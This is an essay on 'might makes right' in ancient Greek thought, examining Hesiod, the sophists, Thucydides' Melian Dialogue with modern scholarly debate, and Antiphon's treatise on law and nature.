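# Might Makes Right in Greek Thought: Callicles, Thrasymachus and the Athenians at Melos

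## Justice, law and nature in fifth-century Greece

"Might makes right" is the view that power determines what is just. The best-known ancient arguments for it, or for something close to it, come from three Greek works. In Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos, a small Aegean island, that it is a law of nature to rule wherever one can. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, the Athenian aristocrat Callicles says that nature makes it just for the superior to have more than the inferior. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of public speaking, says that justice is nothing other than the advantage of the stronger.

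Callicles, Thrasymachus and the Athenians at Melos hold different positions but share a background. They all depart from an older Greek picture in which the gods gave justice to human beings and made sure that just people were rewarded. They also speak at a time when Greek intellectuals were arguing over how much of law and morality comes from nature and how much people made up.

### Justice, law and taking more

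Greek has several related words for justice. *Dikē* can be justice in general, the settlement of a lawsuit, or a goddess. *Dikaiosynē* is the virtue of a just person, which amounts to keeping the law and not taking more than one's share. The word for law, *nomos* (plural *nomoi*), also means custom or convention, and covers the rules that people make or uphold, written or unwritten. The word for taking more than one's share is *pleonexia*, from a phrase meaning "to have more", which can also mean wanting more than one's share, or wanting or taking more than one has or than others have.

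The Greeks had long associated injustice with greed and with breaking nomos. The poet Hesiod, in *Works and Days*, denounced bribery, perjury and crooked verdicts around 700 BCE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* adds theft and fraud to his list and finds that nomos forbids all these wrongs and that greed typically leads people to commit them. More than three centuries after Hesiod, Aristotle still built his account of justice around the same two ideas.

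Greek writers also asked whether justice was good for the just person. Anderson (2024) points out in *Just Prospering?*, a study of Plato and the sophists, that no ancient author seriously doubted it was good for other people. Most moral philosophers today accept that doing right can leave a person worse off and that one should do it anyway. For many Greek authors, proof that justice made a person's own life worse would have been reason enough to give it up. That is why so much of the ancient argument about power and right concerns whether justice benefits the person who practises it.

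### Hesiod's hawk and Hesiod's Zeus

Hesiod addresses *Works and Days* to his brother Perses, with whom he has a legal quarrel, and occasionally to the local princes, who judge cases and take bribes. He tells the princes a fable (lines 202–212) in which a hawk carries a nightingale up among the clouds, his talons piercing her. When she cries out, he tells her that someone far stronger holds her, that she will go wherever he takes her, and that he will eat her or let her go as he pleases. "He is a fool who tries to withstand the stronger", the hawk adds, because he loses anyway and suffers pain as well as shame.

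The hawk talks about strength and the pointlessness of resisting it, but never claims that it is just for him to eat the nightingale. Hesiod turns at once to Perses and tells him to listen to justice and avoid violence, because violence is bad for a poor man and justice wins in the end. He returns to animals more than sixty lines later, at 276–281, and sets human beings apart from them. Zeus, he says, laid down a law under which fish, beasts and birds eat one another, since there is no justice among them, but gave human beings justice, which is by far the best thing. Hesiod thus seems to accept the hawk's point for hawks but deny that it applies to princes. As Anderson notes, it is unclear whether the eating is part of what Zeus commands or Hesiod mentions it only as a contrast. Either way, Hesiod uses animals to show how human beings should not live, and Callicles will draw the opposite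 lesson from them.

Zeus also enforces the law. In a city that gives straight judgements there is peace and no famine, the oaks bear acorns and house bees, the sheep are heavy with wool, and the children look like their parents. Violent cities get plague and hunger, and Zeus wrecks their armies, walls or ships. Thirty thousand spirits wander the earth in a cloak of mist, keeping watch on judgements and wrongdoing. The aim is not always precise, since a whole city often suffers for one bad man. Anderson boils all this down to five theses and calls them the Traditional View of Justice:

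- the gods gave justice to humanity
- the gods reward the just and punish the unjust
- justice benefits the just person
- the rewards are external goods, such as wealth and reputation
- it is prudent, all things considered, to be just

The last thesis depends on the second, and Hesiod knows it. At 270–273 he says that he would not want himself or his son to be just if the more unjust man is going to fare better in court, though he does not expect Zeus to let that happen. This is a large concession, because without confidence in Zeus the poem loses its main argument for justice.

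These opinions were influential. Greek children learned the poets by heart, and Hesiod probably counted for more than Homer on questions of civic justice. Anderson cites a story from the fourth century BCE in which the two compete at a funeral. The crowd prefers Homer, but the king gives Hesiod the prize because his poetry does more to promote justice.

### A rival ideal of excellence

Homer's heroes live by a different standard, *aretē*, which translators render as "virtue" or "excellence". In the *Iliad* and *Odyssey*, it is whatever enables a man to succeed in his role. That role is typically that of a noble warrior, so courage and practical intelligence matter most. In Plato's *Meno*, the title character updates this idea by defining a man's virtue as the ability to manage the city's affairs so that he helps his friends, harms his enemies and avoids harm himself (71e). Polemarchus, in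 the first book of the *Republic*, goes further and defines justice as helping friends and harming enemies.

The two standards conflict only when someone has to act on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a judge who may have to rule against a friend if he follows the law, but who hands down the crooked verdict Hesiod condemned if he helps the friend. A Greek could grow up admiring both the law-abiding neighbour and the man who gets the better of his enemies without noticing a problem. Callicles' praise of courage and intelligence draws on the older admiration for the man who gets the better of his enemies, so his position is less new than it sounds.

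### The sophists, and what became of nomos

The sophists were professional teachers and intellectuals in fifth-century Greece who argued about law, nature and virtue. They travelled from city to city teaching public speaking and how to live, and they found plenty of students in democratic Athens, where a man's career could depend on how he spoke. The main sophists were Protagoras, Gorgias, Hippias, Prodicus and Thrasymachus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) stresses that they had no organisation and no common doctrine. Nearly all their writings are lost, and much of what we know about them comes from Plato, who was anxious to show that his teacher Socrates was not one of them.

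Many of them worked with a contrast between *nomos* and *physis*. Physis is nature, meaning what holds whatever people decide or believe. Gorgias said that the things we see have the nature they happen to have, not the one we want. The contrast requires thinking of nomos as a human product, and earlier Greeks mostly did not. Bett (2023) collects the evidence in *Nature and Norms*. For Hesiod, nomos comes from Zeus. The philosopher Heraclitus said that one divine law feeds all the human ones. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, probably from the 440s BCE, the heroine breaks a ruler's edict in the name of an unwritten law of the gods, yet she and the ruler both call the edict a nomos. By then, evidently, a Greek audience could imagine human law conflicting with divine law.

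How nomos then lost its divine backing is less clear. Greeks were taking more interest in foreign customs and telling more stories about how civilisation began, but Bett argues that neither was enough by itself. The historian Herodotus, for instance, describes the Persian king Darius asking Greeks and Indians how much money they would want to adopt each other's burial customs. Both refuse at any price, and Herodotus concludes that only a madman would mock such customs, not that they are merely local. The first thinker on record as drawing the contrast explicitly is Archelaus, a philosopher active around 450 BCE, who held that the just and the shameful exist by nomos and not by physis.

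Bett suggests that religion made the difference, because once people explained belief in the gods as a human product, it was hard to see law as anything else. One such explanation appears in a speech from a lost play, probably called *Sisyphus*. The speaker says that people first lived like beasts and then made laws. The laws stopped open crimes but not secret ones, so a clever man invented gods who see everything. On this account, the thirty thousand watchers of *Works and Days* are a useful lie. Ancient sources disagree about whether Critias or Euripides wrote the play, and a character's speech need not give its author's opinion. But the speech shows that the idea was in circulation, and anyone who accepted it no longer had Hesiod's reason for being just when nobody was looking.

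The contrast between nomos (law or custom) and nature does not imply that the strong may do as they like, and most people who used it drew other conclusions. In Plato, Protagoras argues that human beings cannot survive together without justice, so that nomos completes what nature begins, while Hippias calls nomos a tyrant because it makes strangers of men who are kin by nature. Aristotle mentions unnamed Greeks who held that slavery is against nature. Antiphon, who wrote on law and nature, thought it most advantageous to respect the laws in front of witnesses and nature when alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both the critics and the defenders of morality took nature to be the real authority on how to behave. They disagreed about what nature requires, so the claim that nature gives special rights to the strong needs its own argument.

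### The texts and their speakers

The Melian conference took place in 416 BCE, in the sixteenth year of the war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides says that he heard some of the speeches in his history himself and got others from informants. Nobody could remember them word for word, so he made the speakers say what he thought each occasion demanded, keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had really said. The envoys' words at Melos are therefore his composition, and no one can now tell how much of the reasoning is also his.

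Plato wrote the *Gorgias* and the *Republic* a generation later but set both in the fifth century. Scholars commonly place the *Gorgias* in the 380s BCE and the *Republic* in the 370s, and few doubt that the *Gorgias* came first. Callicles appears only in the *Gorgias*, which is strange if so forceful a man, with a political career in view, really existed. He may be Plato's creation, though E. R. Dodds, who edited the dialogue in 1959, thought Plato's usual practice was strong evidence against pure invention. Either way, Callicles is not a sophist, and Socrates remarks on his contempt for them.

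Thrasymachus was a real person, a famous orator and diplomat, but historians know very little about what he thought. Anderson quotes one surviving remark, in which Thrasymachus complains that the gods do not see human affairs, since they have overlooked justice, the greatest of human goods. Plato's character in the *Republic*, by contrast, calls justice a very noble simplicity. One remark is not enough to establish what Thrasymachus believed, but it is a reason to doubt that Plato portrayed him accurately.

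### Five claims under one slogan

"Might makes right" can mean at least five things, and a good argument for one may seem to support the others. The division below is a modern working tool that comes from no Greek author, and its labels are not standard among scholars.

- The claim of fact is that the strong do rule the weak. The Athenian envoys make it when they tell the Melians that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".
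- The claim of necessity is that the strong cannot do otherwise than rule the weak. In Thucydides the envoys move on to this when they say that human beings, by a necessity of their nature, always rule wherever they have power.
- The claim of right is that it is just that the strong rule the weak. Callicles makes it when he says that nature itself shows the superior ruling the inferior, and having a greater share, to be just.
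- The claim of self-interest is that injustice pays whoever is able to get away with it. Thrasymachus makes it when he praises the life of the tyrant who wrongs a whole city.
- The debunking claim is that what people call justice is a device that serves somebody's interest. Thrasymachus makes it when he says that every government passes laws to its own advantage and then calls it just to obey them.

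The claim of necessity, that the strong cannot help ruling, implies the claim of fact, that they do rule. The claim of fact does not imply the claim of necessity, because people regularly do things they could have left undone. Neither establishes the claim of right without a further premise, since what happens everywhere may still be unjust. One can also accept the claim of self-interest and deny the claim of right, as Thrasymachus does when he calls the tyrant's life both the best there is and completely unjust. The debunking claim leaves open whose interest justice serves. Thrasymachus says it serves the rulers, while Callicles says it serves the weak majority, who use talk of fair shares to hold down their betters.

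By this division, Hesiod's hawk makes only the claim of fact, and advises the weak not to resist. The envoys at Melos give the islanders much the same advice.

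## The Athenian envoys at Melos: rule by the stronger as a law of nature

In 416 BCE Athens sent an expedition against Melos, an island that Spartans had colonised. Melos had refused to join the Athenian empire as the other islands had, and it stayed neutral until the Athenians ravaged its land to make it join. Thucydides, in *The Melian Dialogue* (the usual name for chapters 84–116 of his fifth book), gives the attackers 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers. Before doing any damage, the two Athenian generals sent envoys to negotiate. The Melian government, a small oligarchy, would not let them address the people and heard them in private. The envoys guessed that the oligarchs feared a long speech would sway the crowd, and proposed discussing each point as it arose. Thucydides therefore writes the meeting as a dialogue, a form he uses nowhere else in his history.

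### Justice off the table

The Melians begin by complaining that the talks can only bring them war, if they show that right is on their side and refuse to surrender, or slavery, if they give in. The envoys reply that they will end the talks unless the Melians discuss how to save their city. At 5.89 they say they will not claim that Athens earned its empire by defeating the Persians, or that it is attacking because Melos has wronged it, since nobody would believe such speeches. In return, they tell the Melians not to expect to get anywhere by pleading that they never fought for Sparta or never harmed Athens, because both sides know how practical people treat justice.

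Translations differ somewhat on what the Athenians say both sides know about justice. In Rex Warner's 1954 version, "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel", which could mean that power determines what is just. In Richard Crawley's 1866 version, right "is only in question between equals in power", which concerns when the question of right arises. Thomas Hobbes's 1628 version, in which people agree on justice only "when the necessity is equal", stays close to the Greek, which means something like "from equal compulsion".

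Bosworth (2009, first published 1993) argues in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue* that the compulsion on the two parties matters here, not their size. In 425 BCE the Spartans badly wanted peace because Athens had trapped their soldiers on the island of Sphacteria. The Athenians had no such need, so they demanded territory, and the talks collapsed. By 421 both cities needed peace, and they agreed on terms that each could call fair. A weaker city could also bargain with Athens over what was fair if both faced some threat, but at Melos only the Melians needed a deal.

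Read this way, 5.89 makes the claim of fact, and not a claim about what justice is. The strong impose what they can, and they discuss justice only with people who can put pressure on them. The historian Simon Hornblower paraphrases the envoys' position as "might excludes right", a phrase that *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue* (James 2024) adopts. This differs from "might makes right", because someone who believes that might makes right can call the conquest of Melos just, and the envoys never do. They ask both sides to stop using the word, and they avoid it even where it might have helped them.

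"Excludes" is still ambiguous. The envoys may mean only that appeals to justice have no effect on a much stronger party, or they may mean that justice does not apply between very unequal parties at all, as many Greeks thought it did not apply between master and slave. On the second reading, the invasion would be neither just nor unjust. Many scholars have read 5.89 in this stronger way. Bosworth does not, and two later remarks by the envoys support him. They say that the Spartans, in dealing with other people, think whatever is expedient is just (5.105.4), and that self-interest goes with safety, while justice and honour bring danger (5.107). Both remarks use "just" in its everyday sense. The first is a debunking claim about one city, and it would be an odd jibe from people who thought that power made things just. The second comes close to the claim of self-interest, since it treats justice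 as a disadvantage.

### The Melians' answers

Since the envoys refuse to discuss justice, the Melians try to recover its protection by appealing to Athens' own interest. At 5.90 they say that everyone benefits when people in danger get fair treatment and a hearing. Athens may fall one day too, and the revenge on it would be an example to the world. This is a reasonable argument for a rule that protects the weak, but it would persuade only a strong party that expects to be weak later. The envoys are not troubled, and reply that a ruling city like Sparta is not so terrible to those it defeats. Rebellious subjects would be worse, they say, but the Melians can leave that risk to Athens.

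The Melians then ask to stay neutral. The envoys answer that Melian friendship would harm Athens more than Melian hatred, because Athens' subjects would take the friendship as a sign of weakness and the hatred as proof of power. The subjects believe that any island still free has stayed so because it is strong and Athens fears it. At 5.98 the Melians object that the attack will make enemies of all the neutral cities, which will expect to be attacked in turn. The envoys worry more about unconquered islanders and resentful subjects, who are more likely to act recklessly, than about mainland cities, which are free and will be slow to take precautions.

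These exchanges are less famous than the passages before and after them, but they matter for interpreting the envoys' law of nature. The envoys defend the attack by its expected results. Conquest will make the empire larger and safer, and Athens will profit more if Melos survives than if it is destroyed. They compare conquest with neutrality and prefer conquest. People who weigh two options normally think both are open to them, yet the envoys are about to say that nature compels the strong to rule.

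When the Melians say that it would be cowardly to submit without trying everything, the envoys reply that the two sides are unequal in strength, so the issue is survival, not honour. The Melians then say that fortune sometimes evens the odds, and the envoys warn that hope can ruin people who have nothing else to fall back on. At 5.104 the Melians put their trust in the gods, because they are standing up for right against wrong, and in the Spartans, who are their kin. Their appeal to the gods relies on Hesiod's doctrine that the gods punish injustice. It also brings back the subject of justice, which the envoys had barred, and this time the envoys have to answer.

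### The law of nature at 5.105

The envoys say that they expect as much favour from the gods as the Melians do, because Athens is doing nothing contrary to what people believe about the gods or want for themselves. Their reasons, in Smith's close translation of Thucydides, come down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. We believe that the gods always rule wherever they have power.
2. We know that human beings always rule wherever they have power.
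3. Gods and human beings do so by a necessity of their nature.
4. We did not make this law and were not the first to use it. We found it in existence and expect to leave it in existence for all time.
5. You or anyone else with our power would do the same.
6. So we have no good reason to fear that the gods will put us at a disadvantage.

The envoys' premise about the gods is their least secure, and they know it. In Henry Dale's translation of Thucydides, they hold "as a matter of opinion" that the gods rule wherever they can, and know "as a certainty" that men do. Their conclusion depends most on the premise about the gods, yet that premise supports at most a claim about what the gods do. Even if the gods do rule wherever they can, it does not follow that they let mortals do the same. Hesiod's Zeus is stronger than everyone, and he uses his strength to punish crooked princes. The envoys need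 a further, unstated premise that the gods do not punish in others what they do themselves.

The premise about human beings makes the claim of fact universal. The envoys appeal to common experience, which supports "usually" better than "always". Athens itself seems to provide an exception. As Bosworth mentions, another Athenian envoy, Euphemus, later tells a Sicilian city that some islands in the west keep their independence because of where they lie. One could save the "always" by saying that these islands' alliance with Athens was itself a kind of subjection. But then "rule" covers so many arrangements that the law no longer explains why Athens could not accept a friendly and neutral Melos.

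The envoys say that the powerful rule "by a necessity of their nature", but nothing else in the passage supports the claim of necessity. Experience can show that the powerful have ruled in every known case, but not, by itself, that they were unable to hold back. If the claim were true, it would free Athens from blame, as a rock is free from blame for falling on a house, but it would not give Athens a right to rule.

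The envoys say that Athens did not make the law it follows, but their vocabulary is odd. They call the pattern a nomos (law or convention) but trace it to physis (nature), which many of their contemporaries contrasted with nomos. Nobody passed this law and, if the envoys are right, nobody can break it. Callicles' "law of nature" is different, because most cities do break it. The law's age shows that Athens did not invent imperialism, but it doesn't support the claim of right because it doesn't show that imperialism is just.

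The remaining claim is a prediction that the Melians would behave the same way if they had the power. It extends the claim of fact to cases that have not happened, and nobody at the meeting can test it. It has some force as a reply to self-righteousness, since the Melians may be innocent only because they are weak. But if they would do the same with a large fleet, that might only mean that they would also do wrong.

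The envoys claim that the stronger do rule and that nature compels them to, but they offer little argument for either claim. To show that the stronger also have a right to rule, they would need another premise, such as that whatever nature compels is just. Some readers have supplied one. The Greek critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus, writing about four centuries later, took the envoys to mean that under the law of nature justice *is* ruling whomever one can conquer. He also thought it shameful for Athenians to say this to Greeks whom they had freed from Persia.

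The Melians were not persuaded. They said they would not give up in a moment a liberty that their city had enjoyed for 700 years, and they offered neutrality once more. The envoys replied that only the Melians found the future more certain than what lay before their eyes. The Athenians then walled the city in and besieged it for some months. After reinforcements came from Athens and there was some treachery inside the walls, the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the men of military age they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 settlers to take over the island.

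### What other Athenians had said at Sparta

Sixteen years earlier, shortly before the war, Athenian envoys at Sparta had defended the empire in similar terms. Thucydides has them say that the allies asked Athens to lead them against Persia, and that fear, honour and self-interest then drove Athens to extend its power. Once most of the allies hated Athens, the envoys say, giving up the empire no longer seemed safe. They add that the stronger have always kept down the weaker, and that nobody with a chance to gain something by force ever let talk of justice stop him (1.76).

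They then argue, as the envoys at Melos do not, that rulers deserve praise if they follow human nature in ruling others but have been "more observant of justice than they might have been, considering their power". They think that Athens is such a ruler, and that if anyone else took over the empire, people would soon see how moderate Athens had been.

This does not contradict the claim of necessity outright, because powerful cities could be unable to help ruling and still have some choice about how they rule. An Athenian could consistently say that nature compelled Athens to have an empire but not to set the tribute at any particular level.

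But this defence is too weak for the envoys at Melos. If a ruler can be more just than its power requires, it is not true that the strong always do everything they can, and Hobbes's version of 5.89, in which they "exact as much as they can", is false of Athens by the Athenians' own account. An appeal to nature then cannot excuse any particular act. It might explain why Athens wanted Melos, but not why Athens killed the prisoners, because a city that has already won can spare people and still rule them. Athens had done so at Mende only a few years before, when its generals prevented a massacre and let the citizens keep their property. It also had overwhelming power at Scione, another rebel town on the same peninsula, but there it killed the men.

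The Athenians at Sparta want credit for their city's restraint, which also raises a problem for the envoys at Melos, who talk as though there were nothing to praise or blame. Aristotle held that people earn praise and blame only for what they do voluntarily. If Athens deserves credit for its restraint, it had a choice, and it can presumably be blamed when it fails to show restraint.

The two speeches may also mean different things by necessity. Fisher and Hoekstra (2017), in *Thucydides and the Politics of Necessity*, note that Thucydides' characters have no single, consistent argument from necessity. At Sparta the compulsion consists of motives, which can be very strong without being irresistible. Mara (2009), in *Thucydides and Political Thought*, observes that the Athenians list the three motives twice, with fear first and then with honour first. Mara thinks Thucydides' narrative of the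 empire's growth, which follows soon after, raises the question of whether anything really compelled Athens to build it. If "necessity" means only that a city has reasons for what it does, such as honour and self-interest, the claim becomes much more believable, but it then means only that power is very tempting.

### Hermocrates and the other half of human nature

Hermocrates, a Syracusan leader and an enemy of Athens, accepts much of this. In 424 BCE he urges the Greeks of Sicily to stop fighting one another and unite against the Athenians. In Thucydides' account, he says he does not blame those who wish to rule, only those who are too ready to submit. People by nature always rule those who yield, he says, but they also guard against those who attack (4.61).

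Bosworth cites Hermocrates' speech to show that the envoys at Melos were saying nothing subversive, and thinks that few of their contemporaries would have quarrelled with the principle. Crane (1998), in *Thucydides and the Ancient Simplicity*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that Thucydides presents as commonplaces ideas that would have stirred angry debate at the time, including the domination of the weak by the strong. Greeks liked to see themselves as generous patrons and protectors of the weak. Hermocrates' speech cannot settle the disagreement, because Thucydides composed it as well as the envoys'. Bosworth's evidence from outside Thucydides is better. The poet Pindar says that the stronger man does away with the right that was there before, and Aristotle concedes that most people accept despotic rule over other cities, though he disapproves of it. Such remarks suggest that many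 Greeks accepted the claim of fact, and perhaps that they excused conquest. But Pindar's line does not support the claim of right, because the stronger man in it destroys a right that already existed.

Hermocrates also makes a point that the envoys leave out, that if it is natural to rule those who yield, it is equally natural to resist. The Melians who refuse to submit are then following human nature as much as the Athenians are. Bosworth accepts this but thinks the envoys have an answer, which is that resistance makes sense between rough equals and is folly against a vastly superior force. That may well be good advice, but it depends on the probable outcome of a siege and not on the law of nature.

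### James: the kidnapper's argument

James objects that the envoys' advice is offensive because of who is giving it. The argument starts from a case by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A child belongs with its parents, and these parents will not get their child back unless they pay the kidnapper, so they should pay. A detective or a friend of the family could say this in good faith, but it is disgraceful when the kidnapper says it, because he has made it true that the parents must pay.

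James thinks the crime is not the only thing wrong with the kidnapper's speech. The kidnapper ignores the fact that he could get the child home by letting it go. He treats the parents as people who can choose but his own conduct as a fixed fact, so he holds them to a moral standard from which he exempts himself. He is also less convincing than the detective would be, because if he believed that children belong with their parents, he would not have taken the child.

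The envoys' argument has the same form. Melos ought to survive, and it will survive only if it submits, so it ought to submit. Submission is necessary for survival because the Athenian army threatens Melos, and Thucydides records nothing that Melos did to provoke the threat. The envoys hint that they could cite a grievance but never name one, and the Melians, who would use any argument they had, find no specific injury to explain or deny.

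At 5.105.2 the envoys describe the Athenians as acting under the compulsion of a law of nature. Yet they speak of the Melians as having a "choice" (5.111.4), and by James's count they use words for deliberating seven times about the Melians and never about themselves. By appealing to the law of nature, they therefore do what the kidnapper does and present their own decision as part of the circumstances, so that only the Melians seem to have anything to decide.

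James argues that the envoys tell the Melians what to care about as well as how to get it. They say that safety should come before honour, and warn that people who ruin themselves to avoid disgrace bring on a worse disgrace, because it comes from their own folly. This is moral criticism, and by offering it the envoys invite the same kind of criticism in return. James therefore rejects the defence that they are only giving practical advice and so have no moral standard to apply unevenly. For James, even "might excludes right" is an ethical position, since it tells the weak how they ought to behave.

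James also accuses the Athenians of hypocrisy, given their conduct in the Persian Wars. When Persia invaded in 490 and again in 480 BCE, Athens refused to submit to a force it believed was far larger than its own. In Aeschylus' play *Persians*, which Athenians watched in 472, about 300 Greek ships face at least 1,000 Persian ones. Modern historians think such numbers are inflated, but James's charge rests on what the Athenians believed and boasted about. The Athenian speakers at Sparta recall risking everything for a city that had only slender hopes. The orator Lysias, a generation after Melos, praises the men who fought at Marathon in 490 for not calculating the danger. Yet at Melos the envoys call it foolish to rely on hope against superior numbers. James draws on the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who holds that hypocrites do wrong by claiming more protection from blame than they allow to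 others.

It seems fair to hold the envoys in 416 to what other Athenians did more than sixty years before, because they speak throughout as "we", which includes both the Athenians who defeated Persia and those now attacking Melos. They disown none of their city's past actions, though Greek speakers could do so. In another of Thucydides' speeches, the Thebans disown their city's support for Persia on the ground that a small clique was in power at the time.

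James's case against the speakers is persuasive, but what they say may still be true. The parents in the kidnapper example may still do well to pay, and an honest neutral might have told the Melians to surrender. Athens did not break the supposed law of nature by resisting Persia, because the law describes what the strong do and does not require the weak to give in. The Persian Wars raise a different problem, because the law applies "wherever they have power", and in 480 the side that seemed more powerful lost. If the weaker side sometimes wins, nobody can be sure before the fighting whether the law covers the case, which is roughly what the Melians meant when they said that fortune can even the odds.

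### Bosworth: the envoys as rescuers

Bosworth thinks readers have been unfair to the envoys. The Athenian assembly had already voted for the expedition, and the generals could not call it off merely because the Melians had a good case. Athens had exiled or fined generals for a presumed failure in Sicily, and had censured others for agreeing terms with the city of Potidaea without asking the assembly. The only question left at Melos was whether the islanders would surrender or fight. Hobbes had made the same point in the seventeenth century.

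On this reading, the envoys are blunt because they want to prevent a massacre. They are speaking to oligarchs, who stand to lose power under Athens and have excluded ordinary Melians, some of whom might have preferred to surrender. Athens demands tribute and alliance but would let the Melians keep their land. Bosworth estimates the island's population at perhaps 3,000, about the size of the invading force, so on this reading talk of justice encouraged people to die for nothing.

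The best evidence for this is what Thucydides writes in his own voice. Some years earlier, the Spartan general Brasidas had toured the northern cities promising them freedom, and several revolted from Athens. Thucydides comments that they judged by what they wished for instead of by sound calculation (4.108), which is very close to what the envoys say about the Melians. Scione was one of those cities. Brasidas praised its people warmly, then took most of his troops elsewhere, leaving it and Mende with 800 heavy infantry between them. Sparta abandoned Scione in the peace of 421. These events support the envoys' warning to the Melians not to count on Spartan honour.

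Bosworth also rejects the comparison with the Persian Wars. In 480 the Athenians had the best navy in Greece and strong allies, and if they lost they could still have emigrated or come to terms. Melos was more like Carystus, a small city that defied Persia in 490, saw its land ravaged and sensibly gave in. James objects that Bosworth is judging with hindsight. An earlier Athenian force had failed to take Melos in 426, and the larger one of 416 needed months, reinforcements and traitors inside the city. The Melians' hopes were therefore not absurd, but they were still poor, since Melos had no fleet to speak of and no promise of help from anyone.

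Bosworth is probably right, then, that the Melians should have accepted the terms, and that Thucydides thought they were unwise to refuse. Most of what James says is compatible with this, because the envoys' advice could be good even if they had no right to give it. Bosworth and James disagree more sharply about whether the envoys had any choice. James points out that the envoys never say they had none, although that would have been the obvious thing for reluctant messengers to say, and that Thucydides reports no debate in the assembly from which they might have distanced themselves.

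Even if Bosworth is right about the orders, they do not support the envoys' claim that rule by the stronger is a law of nature. A vote of the assembly bound the generals, and the assembly could change its decisions. In 427 BCE it condemned the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted from Athens, then met again to reconsider. A speaker named Diodotus argued for mercy, and the Athenians reversed the sentence even though they had Mytilene entirely in their power.

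## Antiphon's case against obeying the law, and an anonymous reply

Antiphon's treatise *On Truth* is about what a single citizen with no special strength gains or loses by keeping the law, whereas the envoys at Melos spoke for a city with a large fleet. Scholars had almost nothing of the treatise until editors published papyri from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt in 1915 and 1922. These preserve three damaged passages, now known as fragment B44. Another scrap followed in 1984. It is unclear how the passages fit together, or whether Antiphon the sophist is the Antiphon who organised an oligarchic coup at Athens in 411 BCE. Ostwald (1990), in *Nomos and Phusis in Antiphon's Peri Alêtheias*, places the treatise not far from the 420s, when Aristophanes and Euripides were also setting nomos against physis.

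### Agreed laws and inescapable nature

The longest passage starts in the middle of an argument, with the familiar definition of justice as keeping the rules of the city in which one is a citizen. Antiphon doesn't defend it, but goes straight on to say how a person can get the most out of justice, and then gives his reasons. Put in logical order, the argument runs:

1. Justice is keeping the rules of one's own city.
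2. People made these rules by agreement. Nobody agreed on the demands of nature, which are inborn and which nobody can escape.
3. Someone who breaks a rule suffers shame and punishment only if the people who made the agreement notice.
4. Someone who goes against nature suffers just as much harm if nobody sees it, and no more if everybody does.
5. Most of what the law counts as just is hostile to nature.
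6. So a person does best for himself by giving great weight to the laws in front of witnesses, and to nature's demands when he is alone.

Suppose a city forbids eating on a certain day. A man who eats in secret suffers nothing, while a man who keeps the fast goes hungry whether or not his neighbours admire him. Antiphon writes, in Ostwald's translation, that anyone who goes against nature "is not harmed through opinion but through truth". In *Conduct Unbecoming*, a chapter on fifth-century ethics, Barnes (1979) gives the example of income tax. Someone who gets away with not paying keeps the money and suffers no harm, while someone who pays frustrates a natural desire to keep it.

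The tax example also shows a weakness in the argument, which leaves unclear how much "nature" covers. If it means what the body needs, such as air, going against it always does harm, but few laws require that, and a tax does not. If it includes every desire, many laws go against it, but frustrating a desire does not always leave a person worse off, since people want plenty of things that are bad for them.

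Antiphon's evidence that the law is hostile to nature fits the wider meaning better. He says that laws prescribe what the eyes should see, the ears hear, the tongue say and the hands do, where the feet should go and what the mind should desire. What they forbid is no less natural than what they encourage. In his view, they make people suffer more pain than they need to and enjoy less pleasure than they could, and even the advantages they bring are chains on nature. Ostwald points out that Antiphon still calls these things advantages. Antiphon has a good case that obeying the law does a person some harm even when nobody is watching, but he would also have to show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

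Antiphon argues against the obvious defence of the law, that it protects us from other people. He considers people who never attack first, people who are good to parents who treat them badly, and people who let an opponent swear an oath in court without swearing one themselves. Obeying the law would be worthwhile, he says, if it helped these people and imposed a loss on those who behave otherwise. But the law does not stop an attacker. Afterwards the victim has to persuade a court that he was wronged, and the attacker can deny it and may win if he is the better speaker.

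This underrates the law, since fear of punishment prevents some attacks, and nobody hears about those. A stronger version of the point, which does not appear in the surviving text, is that other people's obedience protects me far more than my own does, and it still protects me if I cheat when nobody is looking.

Ostwald suspects some upper-class resentment behind Antiphon's view of the law. Only richer Athenians could hold the high elective offices, and they served without pay. At the end of their term any citizen could bring charges against them, and a conviction could mean a fine, exile or death.

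### The truthful witness

In another passage, Antiphon finds that two common opinions about justice conflict. One is that it is just to testify truthfully, and the other is that it is just not to wrong anyone who has not wronged you.

If a farmer testifies in court that he saw a stranger steal his neighbour's ox, the thief loses his property or even his life. The thief may deserve this, but he never wronged the farmer. If justice means not wronging anyone who hasn't wronged you, the farmer has acted unjustly by telling the truth. He has also made an enemy who will look for ways to hurt him, so he has to be on his guard for the rest of his life. Antiphon concludes that testifying truthfully and not wronging people cannot both be just. He extends the point to judges and arbitrators, whose decisions always help one side and harm the other.

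Barnes rejects the natural objection that the farmer harms the thief but doesn't wrong him. The Greek verb *adikein* can mean either "harm" or "wrong", and Antiphon may seem to switch between them. But if it means "treat unjustly" here, the second opinion is only that it is unjust to treat people unjustly, which is trivial. People who held it must have meant that you should not act against someone's interests unless he has acted against yours, and this conflicts with giving evidence against criminals.

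A defender of justice can accept this and change the principle to say that it is just to harm only those who have wronged you *or somebody else*. The farmer has then done nothing unjust, since the thief wronged his neighbour. Anderson takes Antiphon to be saying that the whole system of justice is inconsistent. Antiphon may have meant that, but the example shows only that one popular principle needs to be changed.

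The repair does nothing about the farmer's enemy, though. *From hatred to Injustice*, an article on this passage, treats it as a criticism of Athenian courts for promoting hatred and injustice. The passage also bears on Antiphon's complaint that the law fails to protect victims. A victim who has to persuade a court needs witnesses, and Antiphon has just explained why a prudent man would say that he saw nothing. If everyone did this, the courts would protect people even less than they already do.

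### Advice or description?

Scholars disagree about whether Antiphon is recommending secret lawbreaking. Early readers found political anarchism in the papyri. G. B. Kerferd later argued that Antiphon was testing other people's views of justice, much as Socrates did. Barnes points out that the passage contains no words of command or recommendation. Antiphon states as a fact that secret lawbreaking can benefit a person, and Barnes compares him to a sociologist, who can report something without advocating it.

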